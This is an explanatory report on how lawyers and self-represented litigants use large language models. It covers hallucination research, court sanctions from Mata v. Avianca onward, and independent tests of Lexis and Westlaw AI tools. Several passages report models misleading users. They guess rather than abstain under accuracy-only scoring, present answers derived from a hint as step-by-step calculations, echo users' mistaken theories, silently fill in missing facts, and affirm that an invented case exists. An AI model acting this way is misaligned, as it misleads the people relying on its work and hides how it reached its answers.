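# Can lawyers trust large language models? Drafting support, access to justice and the standard for a legal argument

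## Legal drafting by language models: what is asked of them and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers have used LLMs for research, contracts and court papers. People without a lawyer also use them to contest an eviction, answer a debt collector or start a lawsuit. How far either group can rely on the result depends partly on the program and partly on what a legal text has to do.

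### What lawyers write

A research memo explains the law on some point to a colleague. A legal review applies the law to one client's facts and reaches a conclusion for a lawyer to check and adopt. Both should state weak points plainly. A brief argues one side's case to a judge, though its author still may not mislead the court. In the United States, a civil lawsuit starts with a complaint, which sets out who did what and what the plaintiff wants. Contracts differ from these documents because they set rules for people who are not yet in dispute.

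Take a small dispute. A tenant moves out on 31 March after four years and on 2 April texts the landlord her new address. On 5 May the landlord writes that he is keeping her whole deposit, $1,800, to repaint the walls. Suppose that the state's statute gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit or send a list of deductions, that the 30 days start once the tenant has moved out and given a new address "in writing", and that a landlord who misses the deadline may deduct nothing. (This statute is invented, but many American states have something like it.)

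American law students learn to write up such a problem in a fixed order: issue, rule, application, conclusion, or IRAC. The issue is whether the landlord missed his deadline, which depends on whether a text message counts as writing. The rule comes from the statute and from any court that has interpreted it. Suppose the state's appeals court once dealt with a tenant who had sent her address by email, and decided that an email was "writing" because the landlord could keep it and read it again. Application is the hard part, because a text message is not an email and the earlier decision does not settle the matter alone. But the court's reason applies here too, since this landlord could also keep the message and reread it. The 30 days therefore ran out on 2 May, and his letter came three days late. The conclusion is that he probably owes her $1,800. It should include "probably" because a judge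 could still find that texts are more casual than emails and easier to overlook.

The email decision is a precedent. Courts in the United States and England generally have to follow the earlier decisions of the courts above them, but only on the holding, the point of law that the earlier court decided. A citation tells the reader where to find the decision. For example, a passage used to test models in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) contains the real citation "In re Bernal, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000)". This refers to a 2000 decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which starts on page 595 of volume 207 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A careful writer adds a pincite, the exact page that supports the statement, and often a few words in brackets giving the holding.

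All of this lets a sceptical reader check the argument. A draft of the tenant's case can mislead that reader in two ways. It can cite a decision that does not exist, or it can wrongly say that the email decision "held that text messages are writing". Both are hallucinations, false content that a model presents as fact. The second is harder to catch because the decision is real, so a reader who only looks up the citation will find it.

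### How a model writes, and why it invents cases

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous collection of text. The second, much of which uses human ratings of answers, trains the model to follow instructions. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

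A language model that writes one word at a time can still plan ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of one of its own models, found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes were active inside it before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the candidate "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. "Autocomplete" therefore understates what these programs do. However, the basic process of generating text does not include looking up cases.

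A language model can give a specific answer even when it lacks the information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different, plausible title, but all the titles and years were wrong.

The same group, mostly researchers at OpenAI, set out the cause in *Nature*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, start from an easier task than writing: looking at a finished statement and sorting it as valid or false. Any model can serve as such a sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Test the sorter on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones, and its mistakes put a floor under the model's mistakes in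 writing:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures how poorly its probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are usually small for the facts that matter here, since there are far more wrong birthdays than right ones. So where no pattern distinguishes true statements from false ones, a pretrained model must often write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

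Language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns. They are more likely to invent facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, for example, a model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because these occur very often in the text.

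The form of a legal citation follows a pattern of two surnames, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year, but the volume that holds a particular decision is as arbitrary as a birthday. By this reasoning, a model should be fairly reliable on landmark Supreme Court cases and weakest on the obscure tenancy appeal that a tenant needs, where its errors should still be correctly formatted.

Pretraining is only half of the explanation, because developers then try to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models for the errors that remain. Most of the standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that abstains when unsure. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters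 wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Legal work seems to call for a large penalty because, as Demir points out, a needless "I don't know" means one more search for a lawyer, whereas a wrong citation can reach a court.

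Anthropic's researchers identified one way a language model can come to invent information. The model they studied declined to answer by default, but a signal for familiar names switched that default off. Sometimes a name was familiar enough to trigger the signal even though the model had no other information about the person, and the model then made up an answer. Case names may well be prone to this because they are built from ordinary surnames, but the researchers did not test any.

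### What retrieval, reasoning and agents change

The obvious way to prevent made-up citations is to give the model the relevant legal texts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. A model given the text of the email decision does not have to make up a citation. However, it can still misdescribe the holding, or the search can miss the right case.

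Demir's experiment bears on that last possibility. It used 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, an existing test built from American court opinions. In each passage, a court cites a case and states its holding in brackets. CaseHOLD blanks out the holding and offers five candidates, one of which is the true holding. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the passages replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was correct. Six text-writing models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages, and on the *Bernal* passage all six chose the same wrong one. The results show how readily a model will choose a similar holding when the true one is missing, but the figures are a poor guide to the best systems, because these were mostly cheap models running with little or no reasoning.

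Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short companion to the 2025 paper, reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, especially when it reasons. However, Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The written steps also don't always show how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hard sum with a hint at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the result as a calculation. A tidy IRAC analysis is therefore weak evidence that the model derived its conclusion from the rule.

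An agent is a model that works in many steps with tools such as a case-law search, and the output of each step determines the next. On the deposit dispute, an agent could find the statute, open the email decision, look for later cases that overruled it, write the analysis and then check every citation. This is much closer to what a junior lawyer does, and it removes the most common reason for an invented case. But an early mistake, such as reading the neighbouring state's statute, can carry through to a polished draft. Agents can also face questions that have no answer to find. If no court in the state has ruled on emails or texts, the draft should state that, but scoring models on accuracy discourages that answer.

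In December 2026 the strongest models on general sale are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Much of the published evidence on legal work concerns models one to three years older, so error rates from 2024 may not apply to the current ones. But newer models are not necessarily more reliable. Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

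### The case for using them, and the case against

Most lawyers now use AI, though whether they should is still debated. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts use among the state's lawyers at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, while 30% use Westlaw's CoCounsel, the most popular product made for law. The most common task is legal research (53%), where an invented case does the most harm. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) gives a higher figure for AI use overall, from a survey of more than 700 lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), the American Bar Association's task force on AI has moved from asking whether to use AI in the justice system to asking how to manage it.

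A language model can produce a first draft in minutes, which saves clients money where lawyers bill by the hour. The gains look modest so far, since the Bloomberg survey found no large improvement in efficiency. The better argument for using these models is that they could help people who would otherwise have no legal help. A lawyer's fee could easily use up the tenant's $1,800, and the US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes but not to people in civil disputes.

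That need is large. The Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress founded in 1974, is the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. Its *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* reports that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds lack the money to help 49% of eligible applicants, so they turn away about 1.8 million people a year. Only 29% of the people they do help get full representation, and the rest get advice or some brief service. A family of four is eligible only if its income is $41,250 or less, according to the corporation's press release, *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026). Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) concludes that a middle-class American would almost certainly not get a free lawyer either.

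The 92% figure comes from a survey that the corporation published as *The Justice Gap* (2022), months before ChatGPT was released, so it cannot show whether chatbots have since made any difference. PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a legal aid group's summary of the survey, reports that 74% of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year and 39% had faced five or more. Given this level of need, the fair comparison for a chatbot's draft is often a blank form, and even a mediocre draft may be better than that.

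Language models can invent cases, and American judges have been penalising lawyers for citing them since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. A false citation generated in seconds can take an opponent and a judge hours to check. Courts also face more lawsuits from people without lawyers than before ChatGPT, and someone has to read all the filings. Another concern is that young lawyers learn to judge arguments by building many of them, and those who only edit drafts may not learn to see what is wrong with one. The lawyers in Bloomberg's survey did not report that their skills were eroding, but people are poor judges of their own decline, and the concern is mainly about those who have yet to learn.

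Lou and Shin dispute the access argument. They argue that models do well on tests in which a lawyer has already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. Real people leave facts out. The tenant may never mention her text of 2 April, because she does not know that the deadline depends on it. Lou and Shin cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which models given incomplete instructions filled in the missing facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. In their own small experiment, they rewrote law-exam questions to resemble what people without lawyers submit, and three models did worse. If that pattern holds, better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without, even while helping both. This is a serious objection, but it does not show that the tenant would do better with no help, which neither the experiment nor the studies they cite measured.

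### Three senses of trust

People who ask whether lawyers can trust a model may be asking whether its output is right, whether someone can catch its errors, or whether someone is accountable for the errors that are missed.

A legal draft needs real authority behind it as well as the correct result. The tenant's draft might conclude, probably correctly, that the landlord owes $1,800, but support this with a case that does not exist. Relying on that draft in court could lose her the case, even if the landlord does owe the money.

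Whether someone can catch an error depends on the error and on the reader. A single search in a legal database can expose an invented case, but catching a misdescribed holding requires reading and understanding the decision. A missing fact leaves no trace in the draft, and finding it takes an interview with the client. A lawyer with enough time can do all three, while the tenant can perhaps do only the first. Lou and Shin point out that people without lawyers supply the inputs most likely to produce errors and are also the least able to spot them. Models also tend to agree with their users, a habit that *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, traces to the second stage of training. A model may therefore restate a tenant's mistaken theory of her case in better prose instead of correcting it.

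To answer for a text is to stand to lose something if it is wrong. A lawyer who signs a brief can be fined or lose the licence to practise, and a client may be able to sue for negligence. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* reports that in England the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees most of the country's lawyers, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 and issued a warning notice reminding lawyers of their professional obligations. A model can't be penalised in these ways, so a tenant who files a chatbot's draft under her own name answers for it herself.

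## Mata v. Avianca and the spread of invented citations

Mata v. Avianca, the best-known case of lawyers being held responsible for a chatbot's draft, began as an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyers needed court decisions holding that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline.

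### What ChatGPT invented and what the lawyers did about it

Steven Schwartz did the research and writing. He could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, later questioned both men under oath. His June 2023 opinion, *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel), gives an unusually full account of how the invented citations got into the filings.

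Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He had heard about it from the press and his family, and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention. It replied with a general discussion that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings, and for more cases. He worded each request as if such decisions existed, and ChatGPT described invented ones in its replies.

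Six of the decisions cited in the filing of 1 March 2023 were invented. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true, but he had checked only its style and grammar and had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases cited. Neither LoDuca nor Steven Schwartz, who had written the filing, withdrew it. Judge Castel also searched for the cases without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to provide copies.

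LoDuca asked for another week, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then swore an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One was from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. It opens as a wrongful-death claim by a Susan Varghese, turns into a complaint by an Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and breaks off without a conclusion. It also relies on several decisions that do not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and a lawyer who read the first page or two would have noticed that something was wrong.

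Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw. He gave the court two different accounts of when and why he had asked. On 25 May, three weeks after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, the lawyers first admitted that the cases came from a chatbot.

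### Rule 11 and the finding of bad faith

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal trial court, for example by signing it, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The rule applies both to lawyers and to people without one. It also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a filing is baseless and keeps defending it breaks the rule a second time.

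Rule 11 does not punish people for being wrong or for making arguments that are unlikely to succeed. A made-up decision is different because, as Castel put it, a fake opinion is not "existing law". But he still had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith, because he had raised the matter himself and the appeals court above him requires that finding when a judge does so. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that unreasonable conduct would have been enough.

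Judge Castel based his finding of bad faith mostly on what the two lawyers had avoided learning. Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* did not exist, and chose not to check. He also told the court that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, when it had been the only source of his argument. LoDuca had signed the first filing without any inquiry, sworn to the affidavit without any basis, and lied about being on vacation.

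Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the same conduct, and Castel took into account their remorse, their clean records and the worldwide embarrassment. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" had they admitted the truth in March or April. An early admission may have helped Schwartz a great deal, since Castel thought sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith. LoDuca had less to gain, because signing without any inquiry was already bad faith.

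### How many cases there are

Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, an American court ruled on fake citations from a plaintiff who had no lawyer (eDiscovery Today, 2025). The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin lists both rulings in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), which judges now cite.

The list grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Charlotin was adding about five cases a day between May and October 2026, up from little more than one a day in May 2025, when he added 39.

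Charlotin counts a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. The court need not have imposed a penalty, so a warning adds as much to the total as a suspension. In one early entry, an appeal court in Western Australia noted that a man's authorities were fictitious and dismissed his appeal, but took no further action. Another entry concerns a Brazilian lawyer who sent an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

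The total also does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people now draft with AI. The number of bad filings is uncertain too, because a case reaches the list only if somebody notices the problem and a judge writes about it. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration appeal, a lawyer's brief cited two invented cases, and the government's lawyers mentioned neither in their response. When the judges checked the same lawyer's briefs in two other pending appeals, they found five more citations to cases that do not exist. Part of the list's growth, however, probably comes from greater attention, since judges now know what to look for and Charlotin invites readers to send him cases he has missed.

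British counts vary with the definition used. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 in published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 alone. The Bureau's total includes a different kind of misuse, in which a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the most tear-jerking victim statement it could.

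### Who files them

People without a lawyer account for more of the American cases than lawyers do. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, of Stanford, downloaded Charlotin's data in October 2025 and found 160 American cases involving a self-represented litigant and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. Pfefferkorn then read the court orders in those 114 cases and looked up the lawyers and paralegals involved.

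Half of the 129 law offices in these cases were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%, while the rest were matters such as bankruptcies and probate. The orders named the AI tool in only 34 cases. Some version of ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in 6, Anthropic's Claude in 5, Microsoft's Copilot in 4, and Google's Gemini and LexisNexis's tools in 3 each.

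The data don't show that small firms are more careless than large ones or that ChatGPT is the worst tool. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would fill most of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to make a mistake. ChatGPT would also appear often because it is the tool lawyers use most, at least in Texas. There are reasons to expect small practices to do worse, such as heavy caseloads and no colleague to check a brief, but showing this would require figures on how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI. The safer finding is that even products built for lawyers appear on the list.

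### What lawyers say when a court asks

Four later rulings show what has changed since *Mata*, in the errors and in the penalties.

In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, cited five nonexistent decisions to support a homeless man's claim for temporary housing. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute "requires" councils to house people during a review, when the statute provides only that they "may" do so. When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, Forey drafted a reply that called the mistakes cosmetic and refused to explain them, and the law centre instructing her sent it almost unchanged. A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required a referral to their regulators.

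Forey told that judge that she had dragged one of the cases into the document from her own list of research. He did not believe her, because she could not have researched a case that does not exist, but he could not determine whether she had used AI. She continued to deny it, though she later conceded that she might have relied on AI summaries above web search results without realising what they were. This mistake is plausible. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

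Two senior judges then heard Forey's case together with another and used them to set out what English courts can do. The options range from public criticism to costs orders, referral to a regulator and, at the most severe, prison for contempt. The judges thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The factors they listed for choosing a response include whether the lawyer gives an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

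The American rulings of 2026 mostly concern false statements about real cases. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. The brief described one decision as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the decision had upheld it. Heather Hersh, who wrote the brief, first explained that she had used "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named, found none of the quotations, and concluded that she had drafted most or all of the brief with AI. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

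Mike Sethi and William Rounds, the lawyers in *LNU*, did worse. Sethi described his two invented cases as typographical errors and offered real ones with similar names in their place. He replaced "Eduardo v. Garland", for instance, with *Udo v. Garland*, which has a different page and volume. The replacements did not support his points either. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then admitted minutes later that it was possible. Law graduates without a licence had written the firm's briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The Ninth Circuit fined both men $2,500, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and ordered them to send its ruling to their clients in every pending case. For two years, all the firm's filings must also state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used. The judges wrote that the penalty was severe because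 of the repeated lack of candour, and that an early admission and apology might have reduced it.

Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his prison sentence in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). A member of his staff uploaded the court papers to Westlaw's CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the brief, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief contained false quotations attributed to three real authorities. It also misreported an earlier decision as reversing a longer sentence of the kind Farris was challenging, when the court had upheld that sentence. Howe answered the judges' questions on time, admitted everything and accepted responsibility. The judges thanked him for his candour but removed him from the case, refused him any pay for the appeal,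 and sent their opinion to the court's chief judge for possible discipline and to the Kentucky bar.

Candour seems to reduce the penalty without removing it. The best evidence is what the judges in *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *LNU* wrote about their own decisions, because differences between courts make comparisons less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) describes a lawyer who admitted using AI and was still fined $1,000 and referred for discipline. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit ruling from four days earlier and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a failure. The law firm Steptoe reports that a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in June 2026 because both sides had used invented citations, and barred two of them from her district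 for two years.

Outcomes for clients vary too. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. That happened in *LNU*, where the judges granted the immigrants' petition, and in *Fletcher*, where the court overturned the order that Hersh's side had appealed. Farris, however, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

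### Whether sanctions deter

Castel judged $5,000 sufficient to deter other lawyers as well as the two in front of him. The later rise in recorded cases is evidence against that prediction. Charlotin had found about 150 cases in the two years to June 2025, and he added more than 2,000 in the following 16 months. The rise among lawyers is stronger evidence than the total, since lawyers hear about such rulings. Pfefferkorn had 114 American cases involving lawyers in October 2025. By 18 February 2026, when the Fifth Circuit decided *Fletcher*, the database showed 239. Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse.

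These figures show that a few famous penalties did not end the practice. It is harder to say whether penalties have slowed it, because many more lawyers use AI now than in 2023, and the number of bad filings could rise even if each user became more careful. But the number of users is very unlikely to have doubled in the four months before *Fletcher*, which suggests that much of that jump came from heavier use, from judges checking more closely, or from Charlotin catching up on older rulings. Rulings also come months after the filings they punish. Hersh filed her brief about five months before the court fined her, so the tougher orders of June 2026 could have changed what lawyers file without much effect on the October count.

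Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether getting caught changes lawyers' behaviour. In June 2025 a judge in another case found Hersh reckless and warned that similar conduct would probably cost her money. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appear in more than one case. But getting caught does seem to change how offices work. The firm in *Mata* bought wider access to federal cases and arranged training. Sethi's firm hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief, and the law centre in *Ayinde* now checks all citations from barristers.

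The threat of a penalty also deters only people who know they are taking the risk. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and Howe told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. Sethi and Rounds said that their firm banned AI, and their brief writers probably used it anyway. A penalty can still help here by making the person who signs a filing read the cited cases, whoever or whatever found them.

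Deterrence is likely to work least well on people without a lawyer. Rule 11 applies to them, and some courts have made them pay the other side's costs, but they have no law licence to lose and little reason to have heard of *Mata*.

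## Tests of legal research tools, from Lexis and Westlaw to research agents

Thomson Reuters, which sells the CoCounsel tool used in *Farris*, also owns Westlaw. It and LexisNexis have long shared most of the American legal research market. In late 2023 both companies added chatbots to their databases and advertised retrieval-augmented generation as the solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said hallucinations were "nearly zero". Neither company published test results to support these claims.

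### The first independent test

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the practice guides its in-house lawyers write. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no database to search.

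The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagree or because a court has overruled an older case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not keep only the ones the products got wrong.

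Magesh and colleagues scored whether an answer was correct separately from whether its sources supported it. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is also grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning, it is still correct but "misgrounded", because the source does not support it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or was misgrounded, and called refusals and correct answers without citations incomplete. This definition of hallucination is much stricter than the one behind LexisNexis's promise, which was only that each link would lead to a real document. The researchers point out that LexisNexis could keep that promise with a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education*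 in every answer.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately, meaning that the answer was both correct and grounded. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on 42%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. This partly explains its higher hallucination rate, since a single false statement was enough to fail an answer.

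### How retrieval still fails

Errors can occur in both the search and the writing. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each product retrieved with the answer it wrote, and sorted the hallucinations by likely cause. Many of the hallucinations had more than one cause.

The search can fetch the wrong document because most search systems look for similar wording. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A lawyer often has to work out the legal issue before knowing what to search for. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. Poor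 searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's.

A document on the right subject may also have no authority, because it comes from the wrong state or a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI said a California rule on searching cars was still good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Searching for similar wording does little to prevent this mistake, since a court that overrules a case usually discusses it at length. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, but this may have made its AI tool's mistakes harder to catch. The researchers repeatedly saw the tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it added citations after writing each sentence and left out any with a red flag, so the reader got a false statement with no citation to check.

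The model can misread a document even when it is the right one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, compared with 28% of Lexis+ AI's. In one answer, Westlaw's tool attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of its holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another, it presented as a court's ruling an announcement that the defendant, the company behind the online game Second Life, had made to its users. This mistake is easy to make because court opinions set out each side's arguments, and often a lower court's reasoning, before reaching their own conclusion. In the deposit dispute, the equivalent would be to report the argument of the landlord in the email decision as the court's holding.

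The researchers also expected the products to accept users' mistaken assumptions, but this was the rarest cause of hallucinations, contributing to 6% of Lexis+ AI's and none of Westlaw's. When a question asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process, Lexis+ AI corrected the premise, replying that only intentional conduct can and citing cases. But when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. The low figures are mildly good news for a tenant with a wrong theory of her case, because the tool may correct the theory if she states it.

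### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, but LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that they had quoted the "nearly zero" claim, which was about AI-Assisted Research. A company spokesperson complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. Both objections were fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they ran their questions again at the end of May. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about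 twice as often.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, responded to the retest by writing that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the study included kinds of questions the company rarely or never sees. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with the study's 42%.

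Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, which probably explains much of the gap. They did not claim to measure how often lawyers run into errors in daily work. Their scoring also explains some of the gap, because the 42% does not count merely incomplete answers as correct. Counting all of those as correct would raise the score of Westlaw's tool to only 67%. Thomson Reuters did not release its test data, so outsiders cannot check what accounts for the rest.

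LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* presented the first version of the study as a win over its competitor. The company wrote that it had promised real linked citations and "not perfection", and that a newer version of its product already addressed many of the problems. Two years later, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised reading the study with caution because it predated both Lexis's Protégé and the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025.

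### AI products against lawyers in 2025

The Stanford study did not test any lawyers, so it could not show whether 17% was worse than ordinary human research. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared AI tools with lawyers. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions of the kind they meet in practice, with reference answers. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions and had two weeks to do so, using any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it.

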